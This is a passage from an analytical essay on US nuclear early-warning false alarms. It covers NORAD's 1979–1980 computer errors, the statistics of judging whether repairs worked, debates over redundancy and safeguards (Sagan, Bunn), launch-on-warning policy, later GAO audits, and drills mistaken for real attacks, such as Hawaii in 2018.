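These totals depended on how many missiles other countries tested and on how sensitive the satellites were, so their rapid rise is not good evidence that the system was getting worse. Hart and Goldwater attributed every routine conference to something a sensor had detected or to a change in how the sensors were set up. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), the Pentagon started a Missile Display Conference whenever NORAD's sensors detected a missile launch. The totals would have risen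 during a busy year of Soviet testing even if NORAD's computers had worked perfectly. They also stop on 30 June 1980, before most of the repairs.

Computer errors would be a better measure, but NORAD kept no record of them before June 1980. If it then began to log every error, however small, the recorded number would have gone up even if the real number was falling. The spokesmen's estimate of two or three a year is too vague to be a baseline.

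That leaves Threat Assessment Conferences caused by computers, which were rare and serious enough for officials to remember. NORAD released some information about these conferences for several years after the alarms. In November 1983 its director of administration, Colonel J. H. Rix, wrote to the Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington, and Borning cites his letter for conferences between January 1977 and May 1983. The later record is much thinner. In 2012 the National Security Archive was still waiting for declassification decisions and wrote that more needed to be learned about false warnings during and after the Cold War.

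The available evidence suggests that the most serious computer alarms became rarer. The GAO's list of conferences, published in May 1981, has none after June 1980. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of US nuclear procedures, wrote in the early 1990s that the warning system had continued to fail after 1980 but had not triggered alert measures.

Both sides can cite Blair's statement. Sagan can point out that new failures kept occurring, as he would expect, while the optimists can answer that none of them sent crews to their bombers, as they would expect if the command had learned to contain errors. In June 1980, the same fault led to a Threat Assessment Conference on 3 June but only a Missile Display Conference on 6 June, because the officers handled it better the second time. A later fall in the number of senior conferences could likewise reflect calmer officers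 and better cross-checks rather than fewer computer failures.

### How much a quiet period would prove

A quiet period is stronger evidence that false alarms became rarer if it would have been unlikely at the old rate. From January 1979 through June 1980, NORAD's computers caused two Threat Assessment Conferences, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, a rate of 1.33 a year. If such events happen independently and at a constant average rate r, the probability of none in n years is e^(−rn). At the old rate, the expected number in five years is 6.67, and the probability of none is about 0.1 percent.

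Even if NORAD did go five years without another such conference, the 0.1 percent figure greatly overstates the evidence of improvement, because it treats the old rate as known when that rate was estimated from only two events. A fairer test allows for chance in both periods. If the rate never changed and two conferences happened at random times over six and a half years, the chance that both fell in the first year and a half is (1.5/6.5)^2, or about 5 percent. That would still be some evidence that the rate had fallen.

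Even the 5 percent figure overstates the evidence that the repairs worked, because nobody chose the 18 months at random. People study this period because it contained the alarms, and it ends just after the last of them. A better period is likely to follow an unusually bad one even if nobody repairs anything. A longer baseline reduces this problem. The seven false alarms that Brzezinski counted between 1960 and 1978 amount to about 0.39 a year. At that rate, five quiet years would occur by chance about 14 percent of the time, though his count is only roughly comparable.

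Adding 1978 to the baseline has the opposite effect. Counting the PARCS mistake of that June, there were at least three computer-caused conferences in two and a half years, or 1.2 a year. At that rate, the probability of five years without one would be about 0.25 percent. The bad period was therefore somewhat longer than the two famous alarms suggest. But the 1978 mistake was in a radar's computer system, so moving NORAD's tests or changing its filler message would not have prevented it.

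Another reason for caution is that the system was new. The Air Force had accepted the 427M system, with its 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, only two months before the November alarm. Engineers find and fix many faults in a new system during its first years, so alarms would probably have become rarer even without unusual effort to learn from them. Fixing faults is a kind of learning, but it would show only that NORAD could debug a computer system, not that it had questioned the system's design.

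The GAO's list covers too short a period to show whether false alarms became rarer. It ends about eleven months after the June alarms, and at the old rate of 1.33 alarms a year, a period that long would pass without one about 29 percent of the time. With so short a record, the auditors based their confidence that the repairs would work on examining the repairs themselves.

Suppose instead that the system had a long period with no such conferences. The highest rate reasonably compatible with zero events in n years is about 3/n a year. At that rate, r, a quiet period that long would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring (e^(−rn) = 0.05). Five quiet years are compatible with a rate as high as 0.6 a year, or one serious computer alarm every 20 months. To show that such alarms happen less than once in ten years, a command would need about 30 years without one.

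No version of the 427M system lasted that long. Borning reported that NORAD's five largest computers in August 1984 were still Honeywell 6080s, designed in the 1960s mainly for batch processing, and that NORAD planned to replace them in 1988. Even if the system had no serious alarm from its planned start of operation in November 1981 to the end of 1988, the upper limit on the rate of serious alarms would be about 0.42 a year. The replacement would bring new hardware and software, so engineers could not assume that the old record still applied. Borning also quoted an estimate that 20 to 50 percent of software fixes introduce a new error.

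For these reasons, the statistics are compatible with either a large improvement or a small one, so they cannot settle the dispute between Sagan and the optimists. The details of the repairs are better evidence, since an engineer can work out, without waiting 30 years, which faults a new message format would stop.

### Were the alarms close calls?

The number of false alarms matters less if none of them could have started a war. Huessy calls claims of a near miss "greatly exaggerated" and says that nobody has ever convened a Missile Attack Conference. He adds that two kinds of sensor would have to confirm an attack before the United States treated it as real. Even then, he argues, the country could wait, because enough of its forces would survive to retaliate.

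Borning largely agreed about the alarms themselves, although he was much more worried about the system. He and most others who had reviewed the incidents thought the United States was "nowhere near" launching its missiles. Officers had enough time to notice that the computers were wrong, and under normal circumstances two independent kinds of sensor were very unlikely to give a false warning at the same time.

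Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, takes the opposite view and calls the November 1979 alarm one of the most dangerous of the nuclear age. He writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown's account to Carter contradicts this. Nobody disputes that fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, which was serious but far short of a nuclear launch.

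Huessy's account of what happened in 1979 and 1980 is better supported than his account of how the United States might respond to a warning. He cites a White House official who said in 1999 that the country did not have a strategy of launching on warning and never had. But Borning quotes General Ellis of SAC, who testified that launch on warning was an option "we have and must maintain." Even without a settled strategy, having that option meant officials might have had to decide from sensor data alone. Blair testified that the forces were in practice geared toward such a launch. He described the warning system as "fairly fault tolerant", but not enough to justify relying on it for launch on warning.

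The danger from false alarms depends on how often they happen and how likely each one is to lead to a launch. NORAD's repairs mainly reduced their frequency, while SAC's comparison and the new displays probably reduced the chance that each would lead to a launch. But according to the National Security Archive, Blair believed that safeguards had weakened since the late 1970s, when war planners adopted an option to launch while under attack. Fewer alarms would therefore not necessarily mean a safer system. As a hypothetical example, if false alarms became half as frequent but each became three times as likely to end in a launch, the total risk would rise by half.

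How dangerous an alarm is also depends on the political situation. Borning expected officers to be slower to dismiss a warning as a computer error during a crisis, when Soviet forces might also be reacting to American alerts. As far as the public knew, nobody had tested the American and Soviet systems while both were on high alert. Years of peacetime without a serious alarm would therefore be weak evidence of how the repaired system would perform in a crisis.

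## How safeguards create new ways to fail

The false alarms of June 1980 came from a safeguard, the filler messages NORAD sent around the clock to test its lines. Each message was another chance for a faulty chip to produce a false missile count. If NORAD had used the lines only for real warnings, the fault might have gone unnoticed for months and then garbled a real warning, so the test was worth having.

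Perrow and Sagan regard such side effects as a general problem. A safeguard is one more part that can fail, it may connect parts that were separate before, and people who trust it may take greater risks. But to show that a safeguard did more harm than good, a critic has to weigh the failures it caused against those it prevented, and usually nobody knows how many it prevented.

### The bomber over Thule

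The BMEWS radar at Thule, in northwestern Greenland, was important enough to be an early target in a Soviet attack. If SAC lost contact with it, SAC would have to find out whether the Soviets had destroyed it or a communications line had failed. From 1961 SAC therefore kept a nuclear-armed B-52 circling above the base to watch the radar.

According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, SAC's headquarters lost every link to NORAD and the BMEWS radars on the night of 24 November 1961. The links were supposed to be independent and included commercial telephone circuits, so the loss looked like either an attack or an extraordinary coincidence. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines. SAC then reached a B-52 near Thule by radio, and its crew confirmed that the radar station was still there. All the links had run through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

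On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out aboard the B-52 flying this mission with four hydrogen bombs. The aircraft crashed about seven and a half miles from the base, and six of the seven crew members survived. The crash contaminated the area with plutonium but did not cause a nuclear explosion.

Sagan, who devoted a chapter of *The Limits of Safety* to the accident, argued that an aircraft meant to confirm whether Thule was under attack could itself have produced a false sign of one. The site also had an automatic alarm for nuclear explosions, part of a system with sensors at 98 places in the continental United States and at the radar sites in Greenland and Alaska, according to a NORAD history for 1962. If one of the bombs had exploded near the base, the alarm could have reported a nuclear detonation just as the radar and the aircraft went silent. SAC would have had three consistent signs of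 a Soviet attack, all caused by its own bomber.

A crash by one of the bombers monitoring Thule could have been mistaken for an attack only if it caused a nuclear explosion, which the bombs' safety devices were designed to prevent. But the flights guarded against an event that was also rare, an unexplained silence from Thule when SAC had no other way to reach the base, so even a small chance of a misleading crash could have canceled much of their benefit. The record has one night when a bomber near Thule helped and one crash that might have been much worse, which is too little to show whether the flights made an accidental war more or less likely.

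The flights were more dangerous than they had to be, since an aircraft without nuclear weapons could have watched the radar just as well. According to doc.surf's *1968 Thule Air Base B-52 crash*, SAC continued the mission without civilian authorities knowing, so no civilian official could have asked why the aircraft was armed.

The day after the crash, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air and kept them ready on runways instead, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. This ended the risk of another crash on patrol but made the bombers' survival depend on early warning. That is why a false count on a screen could send their crews running to the planes in June 1980.

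### Looking for the fault on a live system

The alarm of 6 June 1980 was partly a side effect of the investigation into the alarm three days earlier. NORAD was trying to reproduce the error and, without a separate test facility, had to use the live system, so the diagnostic test led SAC's crews to start their engines.

Hart and Goldwater described this sequence plainly, but in the Department of Defense memo of 7 June, Brown told Carter that "a similar error occurred" without saying that NORAD had been trying to reproduce the earlier error.

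NORAD could have asked SAC to ignore its displays during the test, which would have kept the crews in their quarters but made a real attack easier to miss. To explain the fault, NORAD had to risk either a false alert or a missed attack.

The temporary repair had drawbacks too. After 6 June NORAD switched to its backup computer, which used different hardware and software. Brown told Carter that NORAD would lose some of the displays it used to assess an attack in detail. He also wrote that every command post would now receive the same information. NORAD would then see any error that SAC saw, but officers would probably no longer be able to spot false data by comparing posts. On 3 June they had distrusted the data partly because the posts were getting different numbers. An error in the backup computer could have looked the same everywhere, as the simulated attack had in November 1979. The switch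 was still sensible, since the alternative was equipment that had just failed three times.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Engineers add a second channel because two failures at once should be much rarer than one. If each channel fails with probability p when needed, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability p². With p = 0.01, a single channel fails once in 100 attempts and both fail once in 10,000.

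But some causes disable both channels, such as a shared power supply, a programming error copied into both, or a relay station that carries every line. Let β be the share of each channel's failures that come from such a cause. Both channels then fail together with probability

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both channels fail independently. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the total is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about once in 925 attempts. The pair is therefore about eleven times as likely to fail as it would be if the channels were fully independent, even though nine in ten failures of each channel are independent. The first term accounts for most of the total, so the total is roughly βp.

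Adding more channels of the same kind hardly helps. If failures were independent, a third channel would make total failure 100 times less likely. Because the channels share some causes of failure, it reduces the probability only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, or by about 7 percent. Halving β, the share of failures that come from shared causes, would reduce the probability for two channels by about 45 percent. If there is money for only one improvement, separating the existing channels is therefore usually better than buying another.

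The value of β also depends on the circumstances. *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a review in The Nation of Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, points out that multiple communication channels may work well in peacetime but fail in a nuclear attack, which would destroy telephone lines, disrupt radio and blow away antennas. An estimate of β based on years of peacetime records could therefore be badly wrong for a war.

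So far the arithmetic shows only that extra channels may be nearly useless. An addition makes a system less safe only if it brings a new danger. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* retells Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A second engine protects against the first one stopping, but any engine might also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft can fly on one engine, that each engine stops on 1 percent of flights, and that each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fatal fire. The expected losses per million flights would be about 10,020 with one engine, 140 with two, 61 with three and 80 with four. The fourth engine would do more harm than good because the risk of the other three all stopping would already be tiny, and the fourth would add its own risk of fire.

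*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes cascading failures, in which one component's failure causes another's, from failures with a common external cause. The engine fire is a cascade, while the loss of the links in 1961 had a common cause. They need different remedies. A fireproof wall between engines would stop the cascade, but a barrier between two telephone lines doesn't help if both pass through the same relay station.

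### Either channel, or both?

A warning system can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing an attack, and a second channel cannot reduce both risks at once. Suppose each channel has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in some period and a 1 percent chance of missing an attack that does come. If the failures are independent, the results depend on the rule for combining the channels:

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing an attack |
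| --- | --- | --- |
| One channel alone | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two channels can raise the alarm | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two channels must agree | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two of three channels must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two channels, false alarms nearly double if either channel can raise the alarm, and missed attacks nearly double if both must agree. Requiring two of three channels to agree reduces both risks, but only if the channels are reasonably independent. If β were 0.1 for both kinds of failure, the very small figures in the table would all rise to about 0.1 percent.

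The same choice arises within a single sensor. Hart and Goldwater noted that natural phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground can resemble a missile's heat in satellite readings. A more sensitive setting catches more launches but also reports more of these phenomena, and the senators called finding the right balance "a continuing problem".

Whether a false alarm is worse than a missed one depends on what the alarm triggers. Before the summer of 1980, SAC's rule was close to letting any channel raise the alarm. A needless engine start is easy to undo, and the senators called the one on 3 June a prudent step. The case for requiring channels to agree is far stronger for a missile launch, which nobody can reverse.

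Radars detect a missile some minutes after satellites do, so an officer who waits for both to agree loses those minutes. In war planning, the argument over redundancy therefore becomes one about whether confirmation from a second sensor justifies the delay.

### Sagan's three mechanisms

Sagan extended his case against redundancy after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that extra guards might make the facilities less secure, for three reasons.

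The danger of a common-cause failure comes from insiders. A guard who secretly works for the attackers can defeat the other guards' efforts, and any new recruit might be one. If each guard had a 1 percent chance of being an insider, a force of 10 would have about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one, and a force of 50 about a 40 percent chance.

Shirking happens because guards, unlike engines, know they have backups. People do less when they expect others to act, and in an ambiguous situation they may take everyone else's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short theoretical paper that builds on Sagan's article, reaches a similar result for teams whose members find monitoring burdensome: each new member makes all the others monitor a little less, and under some conditions a larger team is less reliable than a smaller one.

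Managers may overcompensate when a facility seems well protected, running it harder or building more like it, and so use up the added safety.

Shirking explains little about what happened in June 1980. When false missiles appeared on SAC's display, the staff telephoned NORAD at once instead of waiting for another post to act. An apparent attack gets everyone's attention, so shirking is more likely in routine checks. A reviewer in The American Scholar applied Sagan's phrase "the problem of redundancy problem" to an August 2007 incident in which six nuclear-armed cruise missiles were loaded onto a bomber by mistake. The reviewer thought that each added precaution makes a system more complex and gives its operators false confidence. The incident would fit Sagan's argument well if the people who handled the missiles assumed that someone else had checked them.

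### How strong are the effects?

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another's performance. He also warned that a facility that expands its guard force in a hurry may overwork existing guards, shorten training or check recruits less carefully. Interviews with guards and other evidence suggested that this was happening at some US nuclear power plants after the 2001 attacks.

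But Bunn denied that Sagan had shown that adding guards is a mistake. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are completely ineffective. Bunn thought it more plausible that each addition reduces everyone's effectiveness by a percentage of what remains. The table below shows the results under both assumptions, counting the defense as successful if at least one guard succeeds.

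| Guards | Sagan: each addition subtracts 15 points | Bunn: each addition leaves 85% | Bunn: each addition leaves 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A facility should stop at two guards under Sagan's assumption, but under Bunn's milder one it could add many more with almost no harm. Bunn argued against a sudden collapse by pointing out that experienced organizations around the world use large guard forces, which they would be unlikely to do if six guards were worse than one. This is a fair point against Sagan's numbers, though organizations can keep a wasteful habit for years if nobody attacks them.

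Bunn also gave reasons why each guard might be more effective in a larger force. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, but they might stay if they expected to win. A larger force can require two people for every critical task, so that no insider acts alone. A single traitor also matters much more among five defenders than among twenty.

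Nobody had published data on how strong any of these effects were, so Bunn proposed measuring them with the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already ran. He admitted that these exercises would understate shirking, because guards know when they are being tested. NORAD's staff likewise could not learn from an announced exercise how they would react to an unexpected display in the middle of the night.

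Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation to see how Sagan's three mechanisms would work together. It begins with eight guards at facilities that need ten. Managers notice the shortfall after a delay and hire more guards until security seems adequate. This works when the simulation leaves out side effects. When it includes insiders, security improves for a while and then declines, because the larger force is harder to supervise and easier to infiltrate. Managers respond by hiring even more guards, which makes the decline worse.

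Shirking alone did not make security collapse. It wasted guards, but security still reached its target, and shirking did serious damage only when combined with infiltration. Overcompensation alone did not cause a collapse either, but it led managers to add risky facilities until the defenses were barely adequate, so infiltration could make them fail. Ghaffarzadegan concluded that the simulation supported two of Sagan's hypotheses, those about common-cause failure and shirking.

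These results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the simulation, a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55 percent, however large the force, so managers can always make up for shirking by hiring more guards. That would not work if effectiveness could fall to zero, as Sagan assumes, so the simulation cannot show which view of shirking is right. Its practical lesson is more convincing: security reached the target and stayed there when managers improved their ability to supervise guards as fast as they hired them. The danger came from adding guards without adding supervision. Something similar happened at NORAD, which constantly sent test messages but had no way to see what it was sending.

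Ghaffarzadegan reports that Apostolakis, in another reply, doubted whether a guard counts as a redundant component, since one guard may not be able to do the whole job alone. Carroll thought the most important effect of redundancy was that it makes people feel safe. Yellman replied that Sagan had overemphasized redundancy's pitfalls.

### When redundancy pays

*Unpacking the Various Meanings of Redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) argues that people disagree about military redundancy partly because they use the word for four different arrangements. The paper classifies these by whether the units are identical and whether the commander can use every unit's results or needs only the best one.

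| | Only the best result matters | All the results are useful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical units | "True redundancy", such as parallel communication lines | "Expanded capacity", such as more armored divisions |
| Different units | "Mission overlap", such as nuclear bombers, submarines and land-based missiles | "Portfolio diversification", such as German fighters and anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War |

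They accept that much duplication serves the interests of military services, contractors and members of Congress. In the 1950s, for example, the Air Force and the Army each developed a medium-range missile, and a general compared the two to a Ford and a Chevrolet. But they think a government with a fixed budget can have good reasons to duplicate a capability, such as the chance that one unit will fail or the difficulty of measuring how well each performs.

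In missile warning, a spare computer of the same model protects against a worn-out part but may share every design flaw of the original. A satellite that detects heat and a radar that tracks objects have much less in common, so β should be lower. The backup computer that NORAD used after 6 June also differed from the suspect equipment, so it was less likely than an identical spare to have the same flaws.

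The rest of the classification suits warning systems less well. If one of two parallel lines delivers a message, the failure of the other does no harm. But if one of two sensors correctly shows an empty sky and the other reports 200 missiles, the false report can set forces in motion, and an officer cannot choose the correct report without already knowing which one it is. An extra warning channel can therefore be harmful as well as wasteful, especially if any single channel can trigger a response.

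### Launch under attack

All these safeguards need time to work, so the protection they give also depends on war plans and procedures outside the computers. The Threat Assessment Conference of 3 June 1980 is a small example. It was meant to settle whether there was a threat, but it prompted Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. According to Hart and Goldwater, the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, while NORAD's own timeline puts the takeoff about three minutes before its formal report.

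A far more dangerous example is launch under attack, or "launch on warning". The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both terms as launching forces after detecting an attack but before the first warhead lands. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the idea became more prominent in policy and missile crew training once warning satellites entered service in the early 1970s, and planners added such an option to the US war plan late in the decade. This looks like overcompensation in Sagan's sense. Better sensors could have given leaders more time to check a warning, but planners also used them to allow a faster launch.

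Brown supported the option as a deterrent. As early as 1970 he argued that the possibility of such a launch would make attacking America's land-based missiles risky for the Soviet Union, since the silos might be empty when the warheads arrived. Odom wanted the option canceled. In the fall of 1979 he wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack, and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Ronald Reagan later adopted a compromise, under which the United States would not rely irrevocably on such a launch but would keep Soviet planners uncertain.

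There was very little time to judge a warning and respond. RAND researchers estimated in 1975 that land-based Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. If the first reliable warning came from BMEWS, about fifteen minutes before impact, that left roughly eight minutes to assess it, reach the president and decide. Satellites could add perhaps another fifteen minutes of warning. On 3 June 1980, NORAD took fifteen minutes from the first false count to assess the data as false, although officers had doubted them much earlier.

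Blair argues in *Mad Fiction* (2014) that this pressure effectively took away the president's choice to wait. He quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, who said that planners had "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead arrived. Blair also notes that missiles from Soviet submarines near the coast might have reached Washington in only six minutes. Even an immediate decision could have come too late against those missiles, which he believes encouraged both sides to consider striking first.

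A written plan for a quick launch matters if officers train for it and have only a few minutes to explain the alternatives. This is true even if, as defenders of the policy can reasonably argue, the plan does not oblige a president to launch and the fear of losing the missiles would exist without it. An official critique during the Carter administration similarly argued that a president could decide in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

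Blair describes how Pentagon investigators found in the 1990s that hackers might be able to take over a radio transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines. The Navy changed its procedures so that submarine crews would not immediately obey an order that arrived without any prior sign of a crisis. The Air Force's Minuteman crews did not get the same protection, because their missiles could have been destroyed in a surprise attack during the delay. Submarine crews could wait because submarines at sea are much harder to destroy.

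The United States loosened the system in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert. Crews no longer waited beside loaded aircraft, as they had during the false alarms of June 1980. But the land-based missiles stayed ready, and Blair wrote in 2014 that many hundreds could still be fired within two minutes. Analysts for the National Security Council had warned in 1960 against launching such missiles on a false warning because, unlike bombers, they could not be called back.

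## Whether the lessons lasted and spread

NORAD planned to replace the 427M system soon after repairing it, and most of the staff who had experienced the false alarms would move to other posts within a few years. Congress's auditors examined the warning computers more than a dozen times between 1985 and 1994, so their reports show what became of the lessons of 1980 as the people and machines changed.

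### NORAD's computers after 1981

Charles Bowsher, head of the GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that NORAD had dealt with the faults behind the 1979 and 1980 failures but that "false events have not stopped." He did not publicly say how many there had been or how far any had spread before someone caught it. His remark is compatible with Blair's view that the system kept failing without triggering alert measures, but contradicts any claim that the repairs had ended the problem.

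Work on the system's other known weaknesses had advanced unevenly:

| Problem | When officials knew of it | Position in September 1985 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No uninterruptible power supply | Late 1970s | Completion due that November |
| Standard computers unsuited to missile warning | 1970 | The Joint Chiefs had lifted the requirement to use them in August 1981, but NORAD was still using them |
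| A communications failure could stop the whole system | Late 1970s | NORAD had installed a bypass with fewer functions |
| Command posts processed the same data differently | 1980 | About half the differences remained |
| Computers needed replacing | 1978 | The target had slipped from 1987 to 1992 at the earliest |

The new power supply fixed a serious weakness. Until then, a commercial power failure could leave the warning computers without electricity for five or six minutes.

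NORAD used one computer system and the other three command posts used another. The GAO's *Attack Warning* (1986) warned that the two systems could assess the same attack differently and cause momentary confusion about its size. Disagreement among the posts had helped officers recognize false data in June 1980, but it was a weaker sign of false data if the systems could also disagree when the data were correct. The Air Force planned to remove these differences by giving all four posts a standard system, though a shared error would then be harder to spot.

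Congress had trouble keeping track of the work. In 1982 the House committee recommended that the Pentagon send quarterly reports on the modernization. The Pentagon testified that this was "a little much for us to do", and three years later Bowsher's staff found no evidence of any. Formal reports to Congress began in February 1990, after the Pentagon had classed the program as a major acquisition. According to the GAO's *Attack Warning* (1991), the first report put the cost at $1.58 billion, but Air Force documents from later that year indicated more than $1.9 billion.

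The replacement program repeated several mistakes from the 427M program. The Air Force began five projects in 1981 and planned to finish them in 1987 for $968 million. By July 1989 no phase of any project was in operation, according to the GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989). In September 1989, the GAO reported that the Air Force had also accepted new communications hardware that failed to meet twelve specifications, ten years after accepting the deficient 427M system. This time the Air Force closed the open items within months, after finishing its tests in February 1990, according to the follow-up to the GAO's *Attack Warning* (1988).

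The GAO's *Attack Warning* (1992) called the program "an example of how not to build a system". Contractors were developing five parts that had to work together, but nobody had drawn up an overall design. An Air Force official said the service did not draw one up when it merged the projects in 1989 because any resulting changes would have added too much cost and delay.

By 1994 the program was eight years late and $792 million over budget, according to the GAO's *Attack Warning* (1994). One new system had to send 30 frames of data a second through another that could process only 3. The auditors had first reported this kind of mismatch in 1988. In tests, the new communications system sometimes failed to relay messages.

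Another fault affected the comparison of sensors, the check that had protected the United States in 1980. When several sensors detect the same threat, each sends its own message, and officers become more confident that the threat is real. Under certain circumstances, the new software could treat these messages as duplicates and discard all but one, so an officer waiting for a second sensor to confirm an attack might never see the confirmation. This fault was more likely to make officers doubt a real warning than believe a false one, but it would have weakened the check they relied on most.

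Auditors look for faults, however, and a late or expensive computer is not necessarily more likely to raise a false alarm. None of these reports describes another alarm like those of 1980. The Air Force also kept the old computers running alongside the new ones until the new ones could pass their tests, a sensible precaution that cost an extra $22 million a year. In 1993 the Air Force began to reorganize the program and made one director responsible for both development and maintenance. The upgrade became operational after 15 years of development and testing, at a cost of $1.8 billion, according to Aviation Week's *Upgrades Complete*.

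### Lessons from the 1960s

Some of the lessons of the 1979 and 1980 false alarms had already been identified in the 1960s. Lieutenant Colonel Ellis Conoley, who wrote *Cheyenne Mountain System Acquisitions* (1990), had 17 years of experience with these computers and played a junior role in investigating the false alarms. He found that the June 1961 requirements for NORAD's first computer system had called for an experimental test facility. In May 1966, the office that completed that system recommended test equipment and a mock-up of the command post for later programs too. It wanted the developers to control both, so that NORAD could not take them over for daily operations and interfere with testing.

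Thirteen years later NORAD was testing software on its live computers. The engineers of the 1960s had written the lesson down, but their recommendation did not bind the people who later refused NORAD the money for a separate test computer. NORAD's planners also knew by 1969 that power fluctuations in the mountain had damaged equipment and sometimes lost or altered data, but they waited about 16 years for an uninterruptible power supply.

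The Air Force also had to relearn how to manage such a program. In the early 1960s, agencies argued over requirements while costs rose and schedules slipped. The secretary of defense then had a single office take charge. It was created in July 1964, with nearly all its staff in Colorado Springs, and the first system began operating within 18 months. The 427M program went back to divided control, and in 1989 the GAO was again recommending a single manager.

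The designs also alternated between separating functions and combining them, and correcting the faults of one approach brought back those of the other. The first system used many separate computers, which engineers struggled to connect. The planners of the 427M system therefore cut the number of mainframes from eleven to two, which ran missile warning, air defense and everything else. This reduced the number of connections but made the software interdependent, and by 1984 many software changes took 18 to 24 months. For the next generation, the Air Force separated the functions again and once more had trouble connecting the parts.

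Conoley also saw how an organization can lose track of its own requirements. In 1986 he supervised the officers who were replacing the communications system. They discovered that nobody had a complete copy of its specifications, not even the contractor, who was bidding on an old version. They also could not identify the user who had set the requirements, so nobody could explain them.

Conoley admitted that he was not a neutral judge. He had led Granite Sentry, the part of the new program that he presented as a model. But the GAO's 1991 report noted that the Air Force had postponed 19 requirements from the project's second phase, four of them for the second time. This casts doubt on his remedy more than on his history of the 1960s, for which he cites reports written at the time.

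### Drills and tests mistaken for attacks

One type of error appears in three cases over 55 years, in which people or computers took a simulated attack for a real one.

On the morning of 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. The operators became confused and told NORAD that a missile would land 18 miles west of Tampa at 9:02, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, whose account relies on Sagan's book. All of NORAD went on alert. The predicted time passed without an explosion, and staff at Moorestown then explained the mistake.

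That morning, overlapping radars that could have contradicted the report were not operating, and the facility that normally told Moorestown about passing satellites was busy with other work because of the crisis. Two days earlier, an unannounced test of a Titan missile from Florida had also briefly looked threatening to the station. Commanders then ordered that radar sites receive advance notice of test launches. The order was a good remedy for test launches but did not cover simulated missiles or satellites. On the evening of the Moorestown false alarm, operators at a new radar site in Laredo mistook another satellite for two missiles.

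NORAD received the Moorestown report directly, so its staff could have learned from it that a simulation could be mistaken for an attack. But 17 years had passed by November 1979, when test data reached NORAD's live displays. The two faults also looked different, since one involved confused operators at a single radar and the other the central computers. Someone who remembered Moorestown as a radar problem would not have thought of it when planning a software test.

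Hawaii's false alert of 13 January 2018 went to the public instead of the armed forces. The state's emergency management agency was practicing for a missile attack during the handover from the midnight shift to the day shift. A supervisor played a recorded script, and one employee mistook it for a real warning, although other workers understood it was an exercise, according to the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018). At 8:07 a.m. he sent an alert to cellphones and broadcasters throughout the state. It read, "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

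The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees emergency alerting, published its findings that April in *Report and Recommendations, Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, January 13, 2018 False Alert* (2018). The FCC blamed a "combination of human error and inadequate safeguards", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The main human error was that the employee had not heard or understood the instructions identifying the exercise as a test. In January, investigators could not yet tell whether he had really mistaken the drill for an attack, according to Next TV's *FCC*. The two shifts had also misunderstood each other, and the day supervisor was not in the proper place when the drill began, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

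The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency realized its mistake quickly but had no plan for correcting it. It had practiced sending a warning fast but not withdrawing one. The agency took 13 minutes to post an authoritative announcement on social media, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alerting system. NORAD was much better prepared in 1979, because its conference calls existed partly to establish whether a warning was real.

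Afterwards the agency began requiring two people to approve every test and live alert, and it asked its supplier to build more safeguards into the software, according to the FCC. It also prepared a correction message for future false alerts, according to All Hawaii News' *Full report -- FCC preliminary findings on Hawaii false missile alert* (2018). The approval rule would work only if at least one of the two people knew that a drill was under way. The correction message would not prevent a false alert but would shorten one considerably.

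WLRN's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reported that the FCC also advised emergency workers to stop using the phrase "this is not a drill" during drills. This resembles NORAD's redesign of the filler message, since both changes made a test harder to mistake for a real warning.

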